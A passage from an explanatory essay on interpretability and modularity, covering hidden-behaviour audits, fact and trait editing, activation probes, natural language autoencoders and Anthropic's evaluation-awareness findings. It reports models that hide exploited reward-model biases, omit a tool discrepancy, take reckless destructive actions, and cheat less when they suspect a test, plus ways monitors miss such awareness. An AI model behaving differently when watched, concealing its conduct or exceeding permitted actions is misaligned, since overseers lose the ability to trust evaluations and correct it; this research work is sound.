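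Tools that read or change activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, and adding a direction for honesty to the activations reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

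Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, yet didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest that the agent may use a tool too little, fail to distinguish useful evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An agent's poor score with a tool therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the tool's output.

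It shows even less about whether the models were modular. None of these tools traced a circuit. The sparse autoencoder listed features that were active on 50 general prompts, so it could easily have missed a behavior that appears only in special situations. The best tool didn't require dividing the model into parts, so auditors can discover at least some hidden behaviors without doing so.

The way the researchers planted the behaviors also limits the comparison. They trained a small set of additional weights for each behavior and left the original model unchanged, so subtracting those weights would remove the behavior. A behavior that develops during ordinary training may be much harder to separate from the rest of the model.

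Narrow training can also change how well the tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined two other collections of models with planted behaviors and found that some models had lost much of their general ability. In one collection, a tool that translates middle-layer activations directly into words worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge. But training on documents left traces in the activations that could make a planted behavior unrealistically easy to find. AuditBench could therefore underestimate some tools and overestimate others.

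### What an auditor can claim without modules

Suppose an auditor finds that a model gave a customer worse advice because it had inferred the customer's nationality. Suppressing that inference improves the advice, while suppressing unrelated features of similar strength makes no difference. This is a presence claim about one response, and it can be true even if the rest of the network isn't modular. It would still be true if another circuit could have produced the same advice, or if other components compensated for part of the change.

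The auditor might also claim that this is how the model usually treats such customers. For that to be true, the same mechanism must recur across many conversations, which the auditor can test, but it need not be separate from the rest of the model. Only a further claim that the mechanism does nothing else requires functional modularity, and Li and Subramani's results are a reason to test it rather than assume it.

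Circuits are poor evidence that a model has no hidden bias, because each search starts from a behavior someone has chosen. To rule out bias in every other behavior by inspecting parts, an auditor would need something close to a modular decomposition of the whole model.

An auditor can instead rely on a method's record of finding known problems, which doesn't require modules. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behavior, and an audit finds 58% of these behaviors and never reports one in a model that has none. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behavior falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor uses only chat, which finds 35.5% of the behaviors, the chance falls to about 6.7%. Even these modest reductions assume that real hidden behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones. They also assume no false alarms, which AuditBench can't measure because every model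 in it has a hidden behavior.

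## Whether targeted editing assumes modules

An auditor can be right about one mechanism without knowing how the rest of the model works. Someone who edits a model makes a stronger claim, that the edit will change one thing and leave everything else the same. For example, a developer might want a model to stop flattering its users but remain just as polite, knowledgeable and careful with dangerous requests.

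A promise that an edit will change one ability and nothing else can be true only if the model is functionally modular in that respect. A looser promise, such as that no score on a list of tests will fall by more than a point, requires only weak links between the target and everything else, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

### Changing one cause at a time

Philosophers of causation have debated how often anyone can change one thing without changing others. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, start from the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, adds that mechanisms must have causal modularity, meaning that it must be possible, at least in principle, to change how one component behaves without changing how the others do. Judea Pearl's theory of causation has a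 similar requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. In Pearl's models, each equation represents one mechanism, and an ideal intervention replaces a single equation without changing the rest.

Woodward's example is a block sliding down a slope:

acceleration = g × sin(angle) − μ × g × cos(angle)

The first term comes from gravity and the second from friction, where μ measures how rough the surfaces are. At an angle of 30 degrees with μ at 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.35 meters per second squared. If you grease the slope and μ falls to 0.1, the pull of gravity stays the same, so you can predict the new acceleration of about 4.05. Causal modularity requires only that the other rules stay fixed when you change one, so other quantities can still change. On the Moon, for example, friction would be smaller because the block would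 press less hard on the slope, but the rule connecting friction to pressure would be the same.

A neural network's weights are causally modular, since an engineer can overwrite any one of them without changing the others. But this doesn't help much with targeted editing, because many facts and abilities depend on the same weights. Targeted editing requires that the abilities themselves can be changed separately.

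In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that many causal systems aren't modular. In a toaster, a bolt joins the lever to the rack, so the rack moves whenever the lever does. The lever's movement also breaks the electrical circuit, and nothing in the working toaster moves the rack alone. You could remove the bolt, but she regards it as part of what makes the toaster work as it does, not as one of the causes operating inside it. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, it would seem impossible to build a bomb that nobody could defuse. In their reply, *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) reformulate their argument but aren't persuaded by some of her criticisms.

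Cartwright mainly argues against the idea that every effect has a cause of its own. Someone who can rewrite a model's weights isn't limited to the causes already at work in it, and can in effect remove a connection between its parts. But Cartwright sees no reason to assume that a system can always be rearranged so that only one of its laws changes. Someone editing a model therefore has to test whether a particular change is possible.

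### How ROME edits a fact

Much of the research on editing concerns single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called ROME ("rank-one model editing"). They first looked for where a model recalls facts, then rewrote individual facts there.

The researchers found the place by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. After the model has predicted "Seattle" from "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. They then restore one activation to its value in the original run. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that activation matters.

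Across 1,000 facts in the language model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

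ROME changes one weight matrix in one of these MLPs. It treats the matrix as a memory that takes in a key (the neuron values that represent a subject) and returns a value (the numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream). The researchers search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and then adjust the matrix so that the Space Needle's key returns it. In a simplified version of the method, the output for any other key changes by:

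change = (new value − old value) × (other key · edited key) / (edited key · edited key)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results, which measures how much the keys overlap. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and another Seattle landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8). The second landmark's output then shifts by 60% of the full amount, and the model may place that landmark in Paris too. A key of (0, 1) doesn't overlap with the edited one, so its output stays the same. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to disturb other facts as little as possible.

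Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They checked how often the model preferred the new answer, and how often it still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects that should not have changed:

| | New answer | New answer, question reworded | Correct answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
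| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Some other methods had conspicuous side effects. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. ROME's edit didn't affect the description of Millikan. But ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so what people would call one fact requires two edits.

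### Finding a fact and changing it

The success of ROME looked like evidence that facts are where causal tracing finds them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit worked there:

success = (new answer's probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

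If it's best to edit a fact where the model stores it, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never explained more than a further 3.2%.

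Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 10 points to the score for "Seattle" and an edit to layer 6 adds 15 points to the score for "Paris". The model would then answer "Paris", although the later layers still raise the score for "Seattle".

Where a model stores a fact and where the fact can be edited are therefore separate questions. Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing requires knowing where a change will alter the answer. An editing method can change a fact without first locating it, and a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer contained the fact. This weakens an argument in *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026), which cites successful editing as evidence that specific skills correspond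 to localized sets of weights, because editing alone can't establish this, though the skills may well be localized.

Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in two fairly small models and traced whole MLP layers. Tracing smaller parts, or subspaces, might predict editing success better.

### Related facts and repeated edits

A good edit should change a fact and whatever follows from it, and leave everything else the same. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, should also change the model's answer about which country the tower is in. Fodor thought that any belief might bear on any other. To the extent that this is true of a model's knowledge, an editor has to decide which further changes are consequences of the edit and which are damage.

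Existing editing methods are often better at leaving unrelated facts unchanged than at updating connected ones. *SAKE* (2025) tested them on models that process sound as well as text. After a series of edits, most methods scored below the random baseline of 27.5% on connected knowledge, while most did little harm to unrelated knowledge.

Small side effects can also accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) found that two older methods reduced a 7-billion-parameter model to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits. A third method, MOSE, did the same by 500 edits, although *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced it, had reported that it preserved general abilities. The two papers used different models and different kinds of edit, so a method that preserves general abilities in one setting may not do so in another.

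Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the damage from repeated edits to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated editing gradually disrupts them. Protecting them preserved much of the model's general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports performance comparable to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000 edits. Another approach gives the model a separate part for edits to change. *EngramEdit* (2026) confined its edits to a memory indexed by short sequences of words, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

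Good scores on general tests don't rule out other damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model and then asked it about 174 facts that the edits hadn't touched. Each question came with a passage that supported or contradicted the model's own answer, and Anand measured which answer the model favored. Editing with a cautious form of ordinary training left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 62.75%. But on the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident about whether to trust the passage, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size did almost no harm.

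The model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of the damage was general. The result for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, is stronger evidence. MEMIT harmed the model's judgment of evidence about as much, but it did far less damage to text prediction and lowered the MMLU score by only 2.25 points.

Anand also tested which of the five layers that MEMIT had changed caused the harm. Applying the changes to any single layer had almost no effect, but undoing them in any single layer removed about half of the harm. Someone who tested each layer's changes only on their own would have concluded that all of them were harmless.

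Three of the five combinations of model and method in this study fell to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits. The edits still appeared to succeed every time, and the standard test of neighboring facts showed nothing unusual, so those two tests can't show that nothing else has changed.

### Changing a trait along a direction

Editors can also try to change a general tendency, such as flattery. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that generates prompts to draw out a trait and its opposite. It uses them to make a "persona vector" for the trait, much as representation engineers make a reading vector. Adding the persona vector to the model's activations makes the model more flattering, malicious or prone to inventing facts, depending on the trait.

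Anthropic's researchers used these vectors on two models, which they trained on data that encourages bad traits. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during training, a method called preventative steering, limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU. The added vector supplies the trait, so training shifts the weights less toward it, and developers leave the vector out when they use the model.

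*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that persona vectors may partly overlap with whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests. The overlap mostly made the models safer, but not when the researchers steered against flattery in a Llama model. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the traits. Each result comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

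How much steering harms other abilities varies widely with the target. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter model toward concise answers left its MMLU score at 60.8%, within 10 points of normal. Steering a 70-billion-parameter model toward a motivational style reduced its score to 36.3%. A comparison with prompting for each style suggested that the steering itself caused most of the loss.

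Traits with separate names may not be separately adjustable. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference to the user. All five mainly made the model act more autonomously and defer less, although one also made it run code and another made it search the web compulsively. The persistence vector changed persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29, so a developer who used it to adjust persistence would mostly have changed autonomy.

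A bad side effect may come from the vector rather than the model's organization. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two methods for finding a vector to reduce one kind of made-up answer in the same model. One vector also reduced a second kind, while the other increased it. Steering only when some condition is met often reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that changing a few attention heads, instead of the whole residual stream, usually preserved more of the model's abilities when the target was a personality trait. This advantage was less consistent when steering toward harmful personas, and the researchers concluded that harmful responses partly share circuits with factual reasoning and instruction following. If so, even a precise tool may be unable to change harmful responses without affecting those abilities.

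### Suppressing an ability and removing it

An edit can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. In the Space Needle example, the later layers still added 10 points to the score for "Seattle" after the edit, so the old fact was still there. It would be gone only if those 10 points disappeared and nothing else in the model could supply the answer. The model would stop saying "Seattle" either way, so its answers alone can't show whether the edit suppressed the fact or removed it. Subtracting a persona vector is also suppression, because the weights don't change. Training a model to refuse questions about a subject also leaves its knowledge of the subject largely in place.

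Removal is especially difficult when the target is a whole body of knowledge. Medicine, for instance, consists of countless facts and ways of reasoning, many of which also belong to biology. An editor can't list them all, and a model may infer some of the deleted ones from what remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that removing an ability once a model has it is extremely hard. They write that models "are not organized in a way that naturally lends itself" to surgical extraction, and recommend keeping unwanted material out of the training data instead.

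Their remark summarizes earlier studies, in which methods for removing knowledge after training mostly left it recoverable. These failures are good evidence against the methods, but weaker evidence about how models are organized. Hase and colleagues showed that the success of an edit reveals little about where a model stores a fact. Similarly, a failed removal could mean either that the knowledge is inseparable from the rest of what the model knows or that the editor changed the wrong weights. If researchers pruned a module for deception, as Ngo proposes, and the model still deceived, they would face the same uncertainty.

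Some safety claims require only suppression. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use tests and additional safeguards, such as monitoring, to support a claim that customers are unlikely to get dangerous instructions from it. A company that publishes the weights can't control what people do to the model afterwards. To claim that nobody can get such instructions from it, the company would have to show that the ability to produce them is absent from the weights and that restoring it would be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

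## Whether monitoring internal states assumes modules

Monitoring a model doesn't change it, so a company doesn't have to guarantee that everything else will stay the same. It only has to detect whether some property is present in the activations, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a sign that the model has recognized a test. Researchers can often do this without knowing which part of the network computed the property.

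### What a probe can read

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which researchers train on one layer's activations from texts they have labeled as harmful or harmless. It multiplies each entry a of an activation by a weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, so that harmful texts get high probabilities and harmless texts get low ones. Developers then choose how high the probability must be to raise an alarm.

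A probe can work even if the model never computes or uses the weighted sum that the probe reads. In the earlier example, two neurons held (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. A probe with weights of about 2.83 and 1.41 would read 3A + B perfectly, although nothing in that network computes 3A + B. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found that in trained networks, removing the direction that best predicted motion hardly affected the network's judgments of motion.

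A probe therefore requires very little separation between properties. Two properties can share all their neurons and most of the computation that produces them, and a probe can still tell them apart if some weighted sum of the neurons' activations differs between them. But it can't separate properties that always occurred together in its training data, as with the "honesty" detector that partly measured formality.

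For everyday monitoring, a probe's error rates matter more than the mechanism behind the property it detects. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for help with a cyberattack, and a probe flags 95% of these conversations and 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 95 of the 100 that include such a request and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct. The absence of a flag is much more reliable, since only about one unflagged conversation in 200,000 will include such a request.

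These figures depend on the test data resembling real use, not on how the network is organized. Suppose real conversations are much longer than the test ones, and the probe catches only 30% of the requests in them. It will then miss 70 requests instead of 5, but total alarms will fall only from about 1,095 to 1,030, so a developer who watched only that total might not notice.

### Turning activations into words

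A probe can detect only what its designers thought to label. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 used to put activations into words, don't require labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced them in May 2026. Each autoencoder has two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the "verbalizer", receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the "reconstructor", tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

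Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders the researchers evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

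This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. To check for a code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

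The method doesn't divide the model into parts. The verbalizer receives a whole activation, so researchers don't have to specify which directions in it matter or what produced them. But this also means they can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is too simple to do much of this.

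Probes also take far less compute than written descriptions. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Developers are therefore more likely to use probes for live monitoring and save written descriptions for investigating puzzling behavior.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model had wrongly identified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which the question had been translated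 into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples.

In another test, the researchers had Claude solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

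These cases show that descriptions can suggest good hypotheses, but not that the model uses the information they mention. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, along with related words such as "carrots". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd. The rhyme may depend more on another layer, be spread over several tokens, or get lost in an imperfect reconstruction.

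A second experiment gave stronger evidence. Researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions also mentioned that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This edit didn't contain the answer, so it probably changed something Claude was using to choose one. However, small changes to the prompt affected the result, and the researchers couldn't reproduce Claude's original behavior through Anthropic's public service.

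Many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false statements. The researchers could check only statements about the text, so they don't know whether statements about the model's own reasoning are wrong as often.

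They also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of reward models, the models that score an AI's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

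An AI agent then had to work out why the model behaved strangely. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes succeeded without seeing any of its training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found a description that labeled this as a known bias of reward models. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed the chocolate habit but not the reason for it. However, the descriptions didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

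The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. It might have recognized the chocolate habit and supplied the explanation from its own training. That would still help an auditor find out what the model learned, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model represented at that moment. One success with one model is also a limited result, especially since tools that read activations added little for most of the models in AuditBench.

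### Readings in release decisions

Developers use internal readings partly to decide how far to trust their behavioral tests. When Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined early versions of Opus 4.6, it found a great deal of test awareness. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

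Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this awareness by choosing 50 random tokens from each transcript and checking whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten Claude never said it suspected a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and adding or subtracting a vector for test awareness changed it in the expected direction. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but only in relative terms, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude recognized a test 20% of the time.

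Anthropic's system cards now have "white-box" sections, which report findings from inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test-awareness rate of about 29%. Anthropic also suppressed vectors for test awareness and related ideas to see how the model would behave without them. The model became more willing to help people misuse it, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its rate of misaligned behavior stayed below that of the unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This experiment is more useful for a release decision than the 29% figure because it gives some idea of how much test awareness had improved the results.

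Anthropic has also used internal readings to interpret bad behavior. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The readings indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. This presence claim makes an innocent misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

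In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the tools' readings connect the awareness to a choice the model made. Scores from 2 to 5 include cases where the awareness was present but had no visible effect, so the other 57% of transcripts weren't all free of test awareness.

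The same post criticizes the card for having almost no information about how test awareness changed the model's behavior. An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one task.

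Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 43% of an audit's transcripts, auditors will find cheating in about 22% of them, roughly a third less than in real use.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. In its August risk report, Anthropic had listed among the limitations of its argument that test awareness might be more common than it believed. Internal readings can show that a test was compromised but can't easily rule this out.

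### What a silent monitor shows

The summary of the Mythos Preview card suggests that the model's behavior in the other 71% or so of transcripts is more reliable evidence. This is reasonable only if the readings rarely miss test awareness, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a clear case in which the readings missed it. In an evaluation where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude often wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading its answers did.

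One reason is that the researchers examined only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. If 1% of a response's tokens would reveal test awareness, the chance that 50 random tokens all miss it is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Examining more tokens would help. But the descriptions contained no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to Claude's written remark, so a monitor has to examine exactly the right tokens.

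Monitoring also has to examine the right layer. With the misaligned model, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the biases of reward models. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who used only the later layer could have concluded that the model had no such idea. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior, may also be hard to put into words, and a linear probe can miss information that no weighted sum of activations reveals.

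In a transformer, everything that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the residual stream, so reading the whole stream at one layer, at every position in the text, would capture all the information passed on at that layer. No current method can do this. The autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows whether that remainder matters for safety. Even a complete reading at one layer could miss a conclusion that the model reaches later. For example, the stream might contain only clues that the model is being tested, such as an implausible name and a convenient temptation, which later layers combine.

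Modularity could help oversight by limiting the routes information can take through a model. Suppose the part of a model that chooses actions were encapsulated, so that information about a test could reach it only through ten numbers. If those numbers carried no sign of a test, test awareness couldn't be affecting the model's choices. An overseer who could interpret the numbers completely could check this without understanding the rest of the model.

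Functional modularity alone wouldn't provide this assurance. Researchers might find a subspace whose removal stops the model from reacting to tests and leaves its other abilities intact, but the information could still reach the model's decisions another way on a different kind of prompt.

Overseers can look for other routes by experiment. They could write two versions of a scenario, one with signs of a test and one without, and run the model on the first while copying in the monitored activations from the second. The monitor would then detect no test. If the model still behaved as it normally does when it recognizes a test, the information must have taken a route the monitor didn't cover. If it instead behaved as it does in the second version, across many different scenarios, overseers could trust the monitor more when it detects no test in similar cases. This is another use of activation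 patching, and it doesn't require a map of the whole network.

Such a result could also go out of date, because pressure on a model to produce harmless-looking readings can make those readings less reliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about written descriptions.

The experiment can't cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. A developer can use it, along with error rates on known cases, to argue that a monitor will probably detect test awareness. To guarantee that test awareness never affects the model's choices undetected, the developer would have to show that it can't affect them by any route other than the one monitored. That would require the model to be encapsulated for that one kind of information.

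## Training networks to become modular

Ordinary training doesn't limit the routes that information can take through a model, and it doesn't keep one kind of knowledge in one place. Researchers have tried to make the parts of a model more separate by penalizing connections between groups of neurons, forcing most weights to be zero, or restricting which experts a mixture-of-experts model can use on each document. In all three cases, nobody decides beforehand what each part is for, so researchers have to work it out after training.

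### Sufficient parts and exclusive parts

A part is sufficient for an ability if the model keeps the ability when the other parts are switched off. It is exclusive if the other parts couldn't supply the ability without it. Csordás and colleagues studied the network that had learned addition twice. Each set of adding weights was sufficient for its own sums, but neither was the only place where the network stored addition.

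Researchers can run a part by itself, or run everything except that part. Here is what they would see in three simple cases:

| Where the ability is | Only part P runs | Everything except P runs |
|---|---|---|
| In P alone | Ability survives | Ability disappears |
| In both P and Q, as two copies | Ability survives | Ability survives |
| Split between P and Q | Ability disappears | Ability disappears |

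Running P by itself can show that P is sufficient for a subject, but not that P is exclusive, meaning that nothing else in the network can handle it. This may not matter to someone who wants a smaller model for one subject, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to delete the subject.

A part P that passes both tests still might not be exclusive. The other parts could contain most of the knowledge and need P only to express it, in which case a little retraining might restore the ability.

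### Penalizing connections between clusters

Filan and colleagues measured how well a network's neurons fall into groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, turned a similar measure into a training objective. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and calculate:

clusterability = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

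If two neurons connect to two others, with weights of 9 within clusters and 1 between them, the clusterability is (81 + 81) / (81 + 81 + 1 + 1), or about 0.99. If all four weights are equal, it is 0.5, which is also the expected value for a random network with two clusters. For a random network with k clusters, the expected value is 1/k.

Golechha and colleagues first looked for clusters in normally trained networks. In an image classifier, the best division into two clusters scored about 0.6. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, a division into two also scored 0.60, but a division into four scored 0.24, slightly below chance. They call such clusters "highly enmeshed".

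They then trained networks to minimize:

loss = prediction error − λ × clusterability

The constant λ sets how much weight clusterability gets in training. The researchers divided each layer into equal blocks, because choosing the initial clusters with an algorithm gave an advantage that didn't last through training. Two rounds of further training raised Pythia's clusterability score for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer reached almost perfect clusterability while still solving its task, modular addition (where sums wrap around, as on a clock), and it seemed to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

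A score of 0.97 makes the clusters look more separate than they are, because squaring the weights shrinks the contribution of weak connections. With four clusters, there are three times as many connections between clusters as inside them. If the connections between clusters share the remaining 3% or so of the squared weight, a typical one is about a ninth as strong as a connection inside a cluster. The clusters are nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, but far from encapsulated.

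The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the circuit for each class averaged 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. A smaller circuit gives an auditor less to examine, though it isn't necessarily easier to understand.

The evidence that clusters specialize is weaker, and the paper's account of it changed. An earlier version reported specialization, citing results such as a cluster in the CIFAR-10 network that was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. The latest version concludes that clustered models form smaller circuits but don't show more task specialization than ordinary models.

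An experiment on GPT-2 small helps explain the change. The researchers divided its MLPs into four clusters, ran the model with one cluster at a time, and counted how many of the four failed on each example. In the main text, they treat this count as the number of clusters an example needs, so the clustered model's low counts look like specialization. But they explain in an appendix that a count of one means only one cluster failed, and each of the other three was enough on its own. On that reading, the clusters are often interchangeable, and removing one labeled "grammar" might change very little.

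The appendix's reading fits the researchers' description of the calculation. No single cluster was enough for about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. The clustered model therefore has more clusters that are sufficient on their own, but probably fewer exclusive ones. The clusters may also have contributed little on these examples, because the attention layers, which weren't divided into clusters, kept running throughout.

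Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced an older method, brain-inspired modular training, in 2023. It gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes connections by their length, so training favors short connections and related neurons end up close together. These positions provide the distances that Ngo noted are missing from standard networks. A 2024 evaluation reported that automated methods found circuits more easily in networks trained this way. The networks in this early work were small.

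### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

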